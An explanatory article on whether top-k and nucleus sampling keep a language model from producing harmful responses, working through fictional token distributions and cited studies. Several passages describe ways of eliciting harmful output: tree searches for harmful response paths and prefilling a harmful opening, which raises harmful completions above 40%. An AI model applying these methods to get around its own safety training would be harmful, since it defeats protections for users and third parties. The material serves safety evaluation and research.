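# Do top-k and nucleus truncation keep a language model from producing harmful responses?

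## How does a language model choose its next token, and what do top-k, nucleus and temperature change?

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens, typically tens of thousands or more. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. Separate software, the sampler, picks one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the longer text. Hugging Face's *Text generation*, a guide to a widely used software library for these models, explains that this loop can stop when the model produces a special end token or when the text reaches a preset length. The response is everything the model writes after the prompt.

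At each step, most systems discard the less likely tokens, which is called truncation, and sample from the rest. Many also lower the temperature, which shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, so after such a request the tokens that would begin a refusal usually have most of the probability, and those that would begin a harmful answer have little. Truncation could therefore remove the harmful answers or cap how often they appear, but whether it does depends first on which tokens each setting removes.

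### Scores, probabilities and whole responses

The model's raw output at each step is a score for every token, its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is greater than zero, so softmax gives every token a probability above zero after every prompt. Training can make a token's probability very small by lowering its logit, but it can't make the probability zero.

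Software can give a token a probability of exactly zero. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, does this for tokens an operator has banned by setting their logits to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. Rounding also produces zeros. In the 32-bit arithmetic that vLLM uses for sampling, a token's probability rounds to zero once its logit is about a hundred below the top one. By comparison, the logit of a token with probability 0.03 is only 3.4 below that of a top token with probability 0.90.

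Those two probabilities come from an example that will serve for every definition below. Someone sends a chat model a harmful request, and the model's distribution for the first token of the response looks like this (the numbers are fictional):

| First token | Probability | Typical continuation |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 | "I can't help with that" |
| "Sorry" | 0.06 | another refusal |
| "Sure" | 0.03 | an answer that complies |
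| "Here" | 0.008 | an answer that complies |
| all others together | 0.002 | anything |

For simplicity the last row counts as a single token. With no truncation, "Sure" opens about three responses in a hundred.

The probability of a whole response follows from the chain rule of probability. For a prompt x and a response of n tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(y₁…yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

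Suppose the model gives a comma probability 0.80 after "Sure", and gives "here" probability 0.70 after "Sure,". Then a response begins "Sure, here" with probability 0.03 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 0.017. Every factor is above zero, so the product is too. Without truncation or masking, every sequence of tokens that fits within the length limit, including every harmful one, is therefore a possible response to every prompt. Only a step in the sampler could make a harmful response impossible.

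### What each setting keeps

Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens at each step and sets the rest to zero. Nucleus truncation, also known as top-p, instead fixes an amount of probability. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration*, introduced it and defined the kept set V as the smallest set of tokens for which

Σ P(i) ≥ p, summing over the tokens i in V.

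In practice the sampler goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the running total reaches p. Whichever rule it uses, the surviving probabilities no longer sum to one, so it divides each of them by their total, the kept mass m:

P′(i) = P(i) / m for a token in the kept set, and 0 for any other.

This step is renormalisation. On the example distribution the rules give:

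| Setting | Kept set | Kept mass | Probabilities after renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | "I", "Sorry" | 0.96 | 0.9375, 0.0625 |
| k = 3 | "I", "Sorry", "Sure" | 0.99 | 0.909, 0.061, 0.030 |
| p = 0.90 | "I" | 0.90 | 1 |
| p = 0.95 | "I", "Sorry" | 0.96 | 0.9375, 0.0625 |
| p = 0.97 | "I", "Sorry", "Sure" | 0.99 | 0.909, 0.061, 0.030 |

In the row for p = 0.90, the probability of "I" is exactly p. The formula requires a total of at least p, so only "I" stays. Holtzman and colleagues also describe the rule in words as a total that "exceeds" p, and on that reading "Sorry" would stay too. Such exact ties hardly ever occur with real models.

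Nucleus sampling at p = 0.97 keeps "Sure" because "I" and "Sorry" together reach only 0.96, and the token that takes the total past p is kept in full. Renormalisation then raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.03 to 0.0303, as it does for every token kept after truncation. Holtzman and colleagues counted this as a fault of top-k with a large k, which keeps tokens that don't belong in the context and then raises their probability.

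Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, while the size of the nucleus depends on the shape of the distribution. If the model had given "I" a probability of 0.99, nucleus truncation at p = 0.97 would have kept only "I", while k = 3 would still have kept three tokens. When hundreds of continuations are about equally good, k = 3 removes nearly all of them, but the nucleus grows to include them. Holtzman and colleagues found that the nucleus tends to hold between one and a thousand tokens. The same p can therefore keep very few tokens at the start of a refusal and many more twenty tokens later.

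A newer filter, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.05, the cutoff in the example is 0.045, so min-p keeps "I" and "Sorry".

Temperature works differently, because it removes nothing. It divides every logit by a positive number T before the softmax:

P_T(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Applying a temperature T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising. T = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a T below 1 sharpens it and a T above 1 flattens it. At T = 0.5 the sampler squares the probabilities and renormalises, which takes "I" from 0.90 to about 0.994 and "Sure" from 0.03 to about 0.001. As the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out, top-k keeps the same tokens at every positive temperature because their ranking doesn't change, whereas the nucleus can shrink or grow.

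The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Most software treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. vLLM does the same for any temperature below 0.00001. Greedy decoding picks the same token as top-k with k = 1, so in the example it always picks "I".

### The order of the steps

Users often set several of these at once, and the result then depends on the order in which the software applies them. vLLM applies masks and penalties for repeated words first, then temperature, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. The manual page for Debian's *llama-server*, part of the llama.cpp project for running models on one's own computer, lists nearly the opposite order as its default, with top-k first, then top-p, then min-p, and temperature last.

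With T = 0.5, p = 0.97 and the other filters off, the compliant opening "Sure" is impossible in vLLM but only rare in llama.cpp, because the two programs apply temperature and nucleus truncation in different orders. vLLM applies temperature first, which raises the probability of "I" to 0.994. That already exceeds p, so nucleus truncation removes every other token. llama.cpp truncates the original distribution first, which keeps "I", "Sorry" and "Sure". Temperature then lowers the probability of "Sure" to about 1 in 900.

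Combining top-k and nucleus truncation can remove a token that each would keep on its own. vLLM's sampling code applies top-k first, renormalises the remaining probabilities, and then applies the nucleus rule. In the example, p = 0.93 alone keeps "I" and "Sorry", and so does k = 2 alone. With both settings, renormalising after top-k raises the probability of "I" to 0.9375. That already exceeds 0.93, so the nucleus rule removes "Sorry".

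Defaults also differ between programs. llama.cpp defaults to k = 40, p = 0.95, min-p = 0.05 and a temperature of 0.80. In the example, these settings leave "I" with a probability of about 0.967 and "Sorry" with about 0.033. vLLM's parameter list has a temperature of 1 and every filter switched off, and those settings alone leave the full distribution in place. A claim about what truncation rules out therefore has to include the settings and the program that applied them.

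### Why engineers truncate

Researchers designed truncation to make generated text more readable, not as a safety measure. Holtzman and colleagues studied the problem in GPT-2 Large, a version of OpenAI's 2019 model, which continued whatever text it received and had no training in refusing requests. They had it continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. Methods that searched for the most probable text produced loops, because each repetition of a phrase made the next repetition more likely. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text, which they blamed on the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of low-probability tokens that together receive more probability than they should.

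Even a small tail can damage a text. If the tail held only 0.002 of the probability at each step, as in the last row of the example, a passage of 200 tokens would have about a 33% chance of containing at least one tail token (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). Once an odd token is in the text, the model has to continue from it. Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, and nucleus sampling came closest to text that people had written. They also had people rate the output, but both measurements assessed the quality of the text, not whether it was harmful.

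Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, used a proof to explain why cutting at a threshold works as well as it does. The proof assumes that the model gives every token at least e^(−δ) times its true probability, for some number δ. If a token cannot come next, its true probability is zero, and the true probabilities of the other tokens sum to 1. The model must then give those other tokens at least e^(−δ) in total, which leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for the impossible token. A sampler that keeps only tokens with model probability above 1 − e^(−δ) therefore never picks an impossible one.

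The argument is sound, but it depends on a strong assumption. For the theorem to cover "Sure", at 0.03, the model's probability for every token would have to be at least about 97% of the true figure. Finlayson and colleagues also give a limit on underestimation that needs no further assumption, which is the negative logarithm of the smallest probability the model outputs. In the example the smallest is 0.002, which puts the safe threshold at 0.998, higher than even the probability of "I". The theorem gives a reason why truncation could work, but it does not guarantee that any particular value of k or p will.

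Finlayson and colleagues concede that the true distribution of a language is not a clear notion, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in. A token has nonzero true probability if some writer might plausibly put it next. The internet contains working, grammatical instructions for dangerous things, and every token in them has nonzero true probability. A sampler that met the theorem's conditions perfectly would therefore avoid gibberish but could still write those instructions. The low-probability tail that Holtzman and colleagues describe may overlap with a model's harmful answers, since those can also have low probability, but neither paper gives a reason to think they coincide.

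### Harm, and two kinds of guarantee

A judge, which can be a rule, a classifier or a person, labels each whole response harmful or harmless. "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I can walk you through it", so the token "I" can't be judged harmful or harmless by itself. Judges disagree, and some are crude. For example, a rule that counts every response without a refusal phrase as harmful will also count nonsense. Any probability of harm therefore depends on the judge used. A proof that covers every possible response needs a mechanical judge, since no person could read them all.

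Fix a prompt, a judge and the sampling settings. Call a response reachable if its probability is above zero under those settings, which means that each of its tokens was in the kept set at the step where it appeared. Let Q(y) be the probability of response y after truncation, and let H be the set of responses that the judge labels harmful. The probability of harm is then the sum

Q(H) = Σ Q(y), over all responses y in H.

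An exclusion guarantee is a proof that Q(H) = 0, meaning that no reachable response is harmful. A single reachable harmful response refutes it, however improbable that response is. A probability bound is a proof that Q(H) is at most, or at least, some stated number. An upper bound limits the risk, while a positive lower bound shows that some risk exists. Lower bounds can be easy to find, because multiplying the token probabilities of any one harmful response gives a lower bound on Q(H).

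In the example, suppose the judge labels a response harmful only if it begins with "Sure" or "Here". With k = 2 neither token is available, so Q(H) is zero, which is an exclusion guarantee. With k = 3 "Sure" becomes available again, and the first step alone guarantees only that Q(H) is at most 0.0303, because every harmful response must start with that token. The difference may not matter to someone who samples once, but it is considerable over many thousands of samples, where only the exclusion guarantee rules out harmful responses.

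The exclusion guarantees depend on the assumption about which responses the judge labels harmful. If the judge also labels as harmful a response that begins "I can walk you through it", and every later token of that response is in the kept set at its own step, the guarantee fails at k = 2. It also fails at p = 0.90, even though "I" is then the only first token left.

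## Which whole responses can still be produced after truncation?

A model's possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, and from there and after each later token, the tree has one branch for every token in the vocabulary. A path stops at the end token or the length limit, and each complete path is one response. Without truncation, a model could follow any path. Temperature cuts no branches, but truncation cuts most of them at every point where the tree divides.

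### The reachability rule

Write K(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) for the kept set at step t, after the prompt x and the tokens written so far. A response y₁…yₙ is reachable exactly when

yₜ ∈ K(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) for every step t from 1 to n.

By the chain rule, a response's probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens. If truncation discards any one of those tokens, the product is zero and the model can't produce the response, even if every other token was the model's first choice.

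Discarding a token removes every response that starts with the text so far followed by that token, and no others. In the fictional distribution, k = 2 keeps "I" and "Sorry" as first tokens and discards "Sure" and "Here", so no response can begin with "Here". But the sampler truncates each step's distribution separately, so "Here" may still be available later. For example, it can follow "Sorry for the wait." as the sixth token if each token after "Sorry" is among the two kept at its step.

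The number of responses that truncation removes depends on the position of the discarded token. Discarding a first token removes every response that starts with it, while discarding the last token of a response at the length limit removes only that response. Rewording the request can also change which tokens are kept, and so which responses can be produced.

Raising k never rules out a response that was possible before, because, for example, the ten most probable tokens at any point are among the forty most probable. The same holds for raising p at a fixed temperature. A proof that no harmful response can be produced at k = 40 would therefore also cover k = 10.

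### What an exclusion guarantee requires

An exclusion guarantee needs every harmful response to contain at least one token that truncation discarded at its step. With H again for the set of harmful responses, the condition is

for every y in H there is a step t with yₜ ∉ K(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

The sampler doesn't check this condition. *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) gives a definition that covers greedy decoding, top-k and nucleus truncation. It requires that, at each step, the sampler chooses only from a part of the vocabulary, no discarded token is more probable than a kept one, and every kept token ends up with at least the probability the model gave it. These requirements concern only the ranking and probability of possible next tokens, so the kept sets would be the same whichever responses a judge called harmful.

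Sampling also covers very little of the tree. To write 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000, the software handles 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 probabilities, all along the one path it takes. Choi and colleagues contrast this computation, which grows in proportion to the length of the response, with the computation needed to search all sequences for the most probable one, which grows exponentially. The condition may well hold for some prompts, but checking it would require the distributions on the other paths, which the software never computes.

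Truncation can't remove a response whose untruncated probability is above a limit set by k or p. A token ranked R or worse has a probability of at most 1/R, because the tokens above it are at least as probable and the probabilities sum to one. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* to work out how far a likely text can stray from the model's top choices. Top-k discards only tokens ranked k + 1 or worse, so a response containing a discarded token had a probability of at most 1/(k + 1) before truncation. For nucleus truncation the limit is 1 − p, because the discarded tokens together have no more probability than that. Every response with an untruncated probability above 1/41, or about 2.4%, therefore stays reachable at k = 40, and every response above 5% stays reachable at p =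 0.95.

Truncation therefore cannot remove a response whose exact wording was common. We can conclude little from this about long answers, because any one exact response of several hundred tokens usually has a tiny probability. A harmful answer that appears often is usually many differently worded responses, each of them rare, and the limit does not determine which of them truncation removes.

### How many responses remain

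With k = 10, the sampler has ten choices at each step, so there are up to 10²⁰ different responses of 20 tokens. The table compares this count with other settings for a 32,000-token vocabulary, the size used in Meta's Llama 1 models.

| Tokens available at each step | Length in tokens | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 (no truncation) | 20 | about 10⁹⁰ |
| 40 | 20 | about 10³² |
| 10 | 20 | 10²⁰ |
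| 32,000 (no truncation) | 23 | about 4 × 10¹⁰³ |
| 2 | 23 | 8,388,608 |

These are upper limits because some paths stop early if the end token is among the kept tokens, and because different paths can produce the same text, for instance when a word can be written as either one token or two shorter ones.

Top-k truncation with k = 10 leaves about 10²⁰ of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token responses, or one in 10⁷⁰. Nearly all of the 10⁹⁰ are random strings of words that no reader would take for an answer. Truncation keeps the tokens with the highest probability, so the remaining responses include most of the fluent text and few of the random strings. The fraction removed therefore gives almost no indication of whether harmful responses remain. Checking all the remaining responses is impractical, since a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,000 years.

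The last row is a nucleus that keeps two tokens per step on average over 23 steps. The average is geometric because the sizes multiply. A nucleus that keeps one token at eleven steps, four at another eleven and two at the remaining step leaves 4¹¹ × 2 = 8,388,608 paths, the same number as one that keeps two at every step. Real kept sets vary more in size than this, both from step to step and from branch to branch. A computer can list eight million responses, so enumeration is a possible route to a proof, but at two choices per step the number doubles with each further token and passes eight billion after ten more.

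### Exact strings that truncation does remove

Truncation makes many particular texts impossible, and research on memorisation, in which models reproduce passages of their training data, has measured how many. The usual test gives a model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether greedy decoding produces the exact continuation. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, instead calculated the probability of the exact continuation under realistic sampling settings, which also shows whether the model can produce it at all under those settings.

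They took 10,000 examples from the Enron e-mail collection, which is part of the training data of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The first 50 tokens of each example served as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. Instead of generating text, they fed the real e-mail to the model and recorded the probability of each of the 50 target tokens under top-k sampling with k = 40 and temperature 1. The product of these 50 probabilities is the probability of the target, and it is zero if any target token falls outside the top 40.

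For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 targets had a probability of zero. Nucleus truncation at p = 0.9 gave slightly fewer zeros, and sampling from the full distribution at the same temperature left all 10,000 targets possible. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model will never produce a continuation that has zero probability given the prompt, however many times someone tries.

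A 50-token target can be produced only if all 50 of its tokens survive truncation, which largely explains the result. If each real token had a 95.5% chance of being among the top 40, and the steps were independent, the chance that all 50 survived would be 0.955⁵⁰, or about 10%. So truncation can keep the real token at nearly every step and still exclude most long texts fixed in advance.

Hayes and colleagues also asked what share of the targets a user could extract with unlimited attempts. Any target with a probability above zero will eventually be produced, so this is the share that truncation leaves reachable. It was 9.04% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 16.07% for the 12-billion-parameter model, compared with only 1.3% and 3.07% under greedy decoding. The larger model had memorised more of the e-mails, and a memorised text has high-ranked tokens at nearly every step, so truncation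 rules it out less often.

In one of their examples, from the 12-billion-parameter model, the real token was the model's first choice at 49 of the 50 positions and its second choice at the other. Greedy decoding took the first choice there, and the rest of its text drifted away from the target. The target would have been reachable even with k = 2, and with k = 40 the model produces it exactly about 16.2% of the time.

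Keeping more tokens can make new responses possible, but it lowers the probability of the tokens already kept. In the example distribution, raising k from 2 to 3 makes "Sorry" less likely and gives a newly kept token such as "Sure" a nonzero probability. Hayes and colleagues found that a larger k sometimes gave lower extraction rates with few attempts and higher rates with many.

Truncation rules out a response only for a particular prompt. A continuation that is impossible after one stretch of a book may be possible after a stretch that begins a few words earlier. When Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a book a model had memorised, they could not know which starting points would lead the model to reproduce a passage, so they moved a 100-token window through the text ten characters at a time. This gave about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby*.

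### The same content on other paths

Hayes and colleagues suggest that the same calculation could measure the risk of any target text, including harmful content. For a harmful response written out in full, a result of zero would prove that the model cannot produce that exact response from that prompt. But a judge labels a response harmful for what it tells the reader, and the same instructions can be worded in many ways, for example with "begin by" instead of "first", or a full stop instead of a comma. Each version is a separate path through the tree with its own kept sets, so truncation can remove one version without removing the others.

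Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that replacing at most two tokens in a 50-token string gives more than 10¹² variants, for a vocabulary of 32,000. Most of these variants make no sense and have zero or near-zero probability. Their paper examines how much probability the sensible ones have.

To find out, they set k = 40 and again used 50 tokens as a prompt and 50 as a target. They counted a response as a near-copy if at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the target. They could not add up the probabilities of all near-copies, so they used beam search, which extends a fixed number of promising partial texts side by side and drops the weakest at each step. With 20 partial texts, it returns up to 800 complete ones, each with its exact probability after truncation. The total probability of the near-copies among them is a lower bound on the chance of producing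 any near-copy, because the search can miss some but never includes one that the sampler could not produce.

They ran this on *The Great Gatsby* with Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. For the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, they found 1,289 passages whose exact text had a probability of zero but whose near-copies had a combined probability of at least 0.001, their threshold for successful extraction. In some cases that combined probability was above 0.85, yet someone who checked only the exact text would have concluded that the model could not reproduce the passage.

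The differences between a book's wording and the wording the model learned are often trivial. In one passage, the only difference is a space after a dash ("money— that" versus "money—that"). The model may have learned a slightly different wording because it saw several editions during training.

The effect also appeared outside that book. For the smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public, the exact text had a probability of zero for nearly half of the Wikipedia passages that the method could extract. When the researchers tried the method on the OLMo 2 models with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after training ended, it extracted almost none. The near-copies therefore come from memory, not from a loose definition of a near-copy.

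Both studies used models that continue a text and did not look at harmful requests, so their percentages don't measure how often a chat model would write something harmful. The relation between a string and its neighbours does carry over, and the studies probably understate the problem it poses. Five edits in 50 tokens leave most of the wording in place, but a paraphrase of a set of instructions can change nearly every word and still tell the reader the same thing.

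Closeness in wording is also only a rough guide to closeness in content. In another example from Hayes and colleagues, greedy decoding reproduced an article on a Polish village with under 1% of the characters different, but it put the village south-west of a neighbouring town instead of east of it. Similarly, a harmful recipe with one wrong quantity might fail, and a judge who knew the subject might label it harmless. A paraphrase with very different wording can still be harmful. An exclusion guarantee therefore has to follow the judge's labels across the whole tree, because distance from a known harmful text can't replace them.

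### When truncation discards the end token

Some low-probability tokens are ones the user wants, and the clearest example is the end token. It is in the vocabulary like any other token, and its probability is low at most steps of a long text. If truncation discards it at every step, the text cannot end.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that truncation can make text run on forever even when the model itself always stops. They call a decoding method incomplete if it considers only part of the vocabulary at each step. Their example is a small network that gives every ordinary token a positive logit and the end token a negative one, so the end token always ranks last. The logits are bounded, so the end token's probability stays above some positive constant ξ at every step. Without truncation, the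 chance that the text is still running after t steps is therefore at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero. With top-k truncation at any k smaller than the vocabulary, the end token is never available, so the text never ends.

In the tree, truncation removes the last branch of every path that finishes, so no response can finish, whether harmful or harmless. This gives little protection in practice, because real software stops generating at a length limit and a judge can find a response harmful long before its last token.

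The proof shows only that such a model exists, so Welleck and colleagues tested trained ones. They had two kinds of small recurrent network continue sentences from Wikipedia and counted the continuations still running after 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of anything in training. Sampling from the full distribution always ended within that limit. Greedy decoding failed to end for about 12% of the prompts with the simpler network and about 1.5% with the other. Truncated sampling failed at rates of 0.01% at k = 2 and between 0.06% and 0.13% at p = 0.2, and less often as k and p grew. With the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, greedy decoding ran past a shorter limit of 500 tokens for 37.91% of the prompts.

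These models are old and small, and the rates for truncated sampling are tiny even at settings much tighter than people normally use, so a user of a current chat model is unlikely to notice the problem. The result still shows that truncation can remove a class of responses people want to keep, for the same reason that it removes gibberish.

Welleck and colleagues fixed this by changing top-k and nucleus truncation to always keep the end token. They proved that the text then ends with probability one if the model's logits are bounded. They also built a model whose end token grows more probable with every step, which reduced GPT-2's rate of non-ending outputs to zero but made it worse at predicting ordinary text.

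Choi and colleagues relaxed that second design, because the probability of stopping doesn't rise steadily in ordinary language. A text may well stop after "I am a boy", but if it continues with "and you are a girl", the probability of stopping has to fall after "and". Their model lets it fall, as long as it stays above 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ at step t, where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound passes one half at step 693. From then on the end token is always the most probable, so no setting of k or p can discard it.

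Both repairs rely on a single known token ending a text, so an engineer can make an exception for that token. Harmful responses can't be prevented by banning one token, because no single token marks a response as harmful, and the words in harmful answers are mostly words that harmless answers need too.

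## Why can harmful responses survive truncation?

Truncation ranks tokens only by how likely they are to come next, regardless of the text that would follow them. The token that leads into a harmful answer can be as ordinary as "can", which stays if it ranks high enough. Whether harmful responses survive therefore depends on how the model spreads its probability over the possible openings and the words that come after them.

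### The example, one step further

In the fictional distribution for a harmful request, the model begins with "I" 90% of the time. Suppose that after "I" the next-token distribution is this:

| Second token | Probability |
|---|---|
| " can't" | 0.98 |
| " can" | 0.015 |
| all others together | 0.005 |

The last row again counts as a single token. Assume that every response beginning with "Sure", "Here" or "I can" is harmful and that every other response is a refusal. Without truncation, the probability of harm is

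0.03 + 0.008 + 0.90 × 0.015 = 0.0515, or about 5.2%.

Truncation at both steps changes it as follows:

| Setting | Kept first tokens | Kept after "I" | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all | all | 5.2% |
| k = 3 | "I", "Sorry", "Sure" | all three | 4.4% |
| p = 0.97 | "I", "Sorry", "Sure" | " can't" | 3.0% |
| k = 2 | "I", "Sorry" | " can't", " can" | 1.4% |
| p = 0.95 | "I", "Sorry" | " can't" | 0 |

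With k = 2, the sampler discards "Sure" and "Here", which carried most of the risk. But it also keeps two tokens after "I", and the second is " can". After renormalisation, "I" has a probability of 0.9375 and " can" has a probability of 0.015 / 0.995, so the probability of "I can" is about 0.014. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps the same first tokens, so the two settings look equally safe if only the first token is inspected. After "I", however, " can't" alone exceeds 0.95, so nucleus sampling discards " can".

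### Fixed and shrinking kept sets

Top-k always keeps k tokens, however improbable they are. If the probability of " can" fell to one in a million but " can" still ranked second, k = 2 would keep it, so harmful responses would become very rare but remain possible. Nucleus truncation keeps only the most probable token once that token's probability reaches p. This happens most readily in refusals to plainly harmful requests, because the model puts nearly all its probability on a few stock words.

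Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, use this difference to explain one of their results. Their program searches the tree of possible responses for harmful ones, and with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B it succeeded on far more requests under top-k than under nucleus truncation. They argue that nucleus truncation filters out most tokens other than strong signs of refusal, whereas top-k also keeps low-probability tokens that may bypass the safety training. The size of their search fits this explanation. At the model's default settings (p = 0.9, temperature 0.6), the search had an average of about 2.33 tokens to choose from at each step, and about 1.77 for the 70B version. The smallest top-k setting they tried, k = 5, keeps five tokens at every step. The true nucleus may be somewhat larger than these averages because their search also dropped paths below a probability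 threshold.

A search program deliberately looks for improbable paths, but a sampler seldom takes them, so the gap between nucleus and top-k truncation can be small in ordinary use. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for instance, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model gave unsafe answers to 3.4% of one set of test prompts at p = 0.9 and to 4.1% at k = 50, both at temperature 1.

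The advantage of the nucleus can also depend on a small margin. Suppose the model had given " can't" a probability of 0.93 and " can" 0.065. At p = 0.95 the nucleus would then need a second token, so " can" would stay, and the chance of harm would jump from zero to about 6.1%, even though the probability of refusal before truncation would have fallen only slightly.

A harmful response can also survive truncation because the model words its refusals in many different ways. Suppose refusals still have a total probability of 0.96 at the first step, but "I" has 0.80 and sixteen other refusing openings have 0.01 each. "Sure", at 0.03, now ranks second, and both k = 2 and p = 0.95 keep it. In the original example, "Sure" also had 0.03 but ranked third, behind "Sorry", and both settings discarded it.

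Real refusals are often very uniform, which helps truncation. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) examined the greedy responses of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to 100 harmful requests. The model refused 91, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I".

Many developers recommend using both filters together. Lin and colleagues list p = 0.95 with k = 64 as the default for Google's Gemma 3 4B, and p = 0.95 with k = 20 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. With both filters, the nucleus rule can still reduce the kept set to one token, and top-k only caps the set at steps where many continuations are plausible. Those steps are common in long answers, including harmful ones.

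### Why the opening matters

The example assumes that every response beginning with "Sure" is harmful. For a real model, the probability of a harmful response is the probability of a compliant opening multiplied by the probability that the rest is harmful given that opening. Safety training mostly affects the probability of a compliant opening.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two open chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-IT, on 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Each model also has a base version, which developers trained only to continue text. They trained the chat version further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

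They then wrote such a refusing opening into the responses of the base models, which had no safety training, and let them continue. The share of instructions that the base Llama 2 answered harmfully fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, and "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best. For the base Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models were therefore already capable of most of what looks like safe behaviour, and training the chat versions to produce the first few words would have been enough to bring it out.

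To test whether training had changed little beyond the first few tokens of a response, Qi and colleagues gave the base and chat models the same instructions and harmful answers, then compared their next-token distributions at every position. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so deep inside a harmful answer, the chat model predicts the next token much as the base model does.

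In a third test, the researchers began the response with the first tokens of a harmful answer and sampled the rest. The table shows the share of harmful outcomes for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after they trained it further to refuse partway through a harmful answer.

| Harmful tokens already written | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
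| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The original model's rate was near zero without a harmful opening, above 40% with five tokens of one, and only 15 points higher with forty. These rates estimate the second factor, the chance of harm on branches where a compliant opening has survived truncation. They don't measure harm in normal use, because an ordinary user of a chat service often can't write the opening of the model's response. If the chance is about a half, "Sure" in the example contributes 1.5% at k = 3 instead of 3.0%, so the example overstates the risk by about 1.5 percentage points.

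Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero but, if that token appears anyway, gives every remaining token a probability of one. The full harmful answer would then be impossible, but only because of its first token. Truncation can produce nearly this situation by discarding "Sure", but it blocks only the opening it discards. The model can still sample another compliant opening that stays in the kept set, such as "I can", and reach the same unprotected continuation.

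The later tokens of a harmful response survive truncation because they become probable. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) took 256 harmful requests, each with one written refusal and one written harmful answer, and recorded the probability that two base models gave to each next token of those texts. After the first positions, the average rose sharply to around 0.5 for both the harmful answers and the refusals. No setting of k or p can discard a token with a probability above 0.5. Individual tokens can fall well below the average, but p = 0.95 keeps every token above 5%, and k = 40 keeps every token above about 2.4%. Truncation might therefore stop the first word of a harmful answer, but it lets most of the later ones through.

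### Why training stops at the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train chat models. In one stage, a model learns to imitate responses written by people, who don't write answers that begin with harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In another stage, developers score responses that the model itself generates. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever generates a harmful beginning, so training rarely penalizes what it would write after one.

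Lyu and colleagues give another reason, based on the training gradient. When a model is trained to reproduce a token, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model already gives the token. After "I cannot", a base model already gives high probability to the rest of a refusal. At q = 0.99 the gradient is a hundredth of its maximum, while for an unexpected first word it is close to the maximum. Their theorem assumes that q gets arbitrarily close to 1 as the text goes on. The average they measured, 0.5, does not support this, though they call the measurement a soft version of the assumption. At q = 0.5 the gradient is still half its maximum, so this effect can explain part of the concentration on early tokens but probably not all of it.

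Training can change this pattern, as the right-hand column of the table shows. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a harmful answer of up to 100 tokens breaks off and a refusal follows. Training on them made the chat model differ from the base model at later positions too. On their own set of instructions, varying the sampling settings produced harmful answers 54.9% of the time before this training and 11.3% after. The model's score on a standard comparison of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

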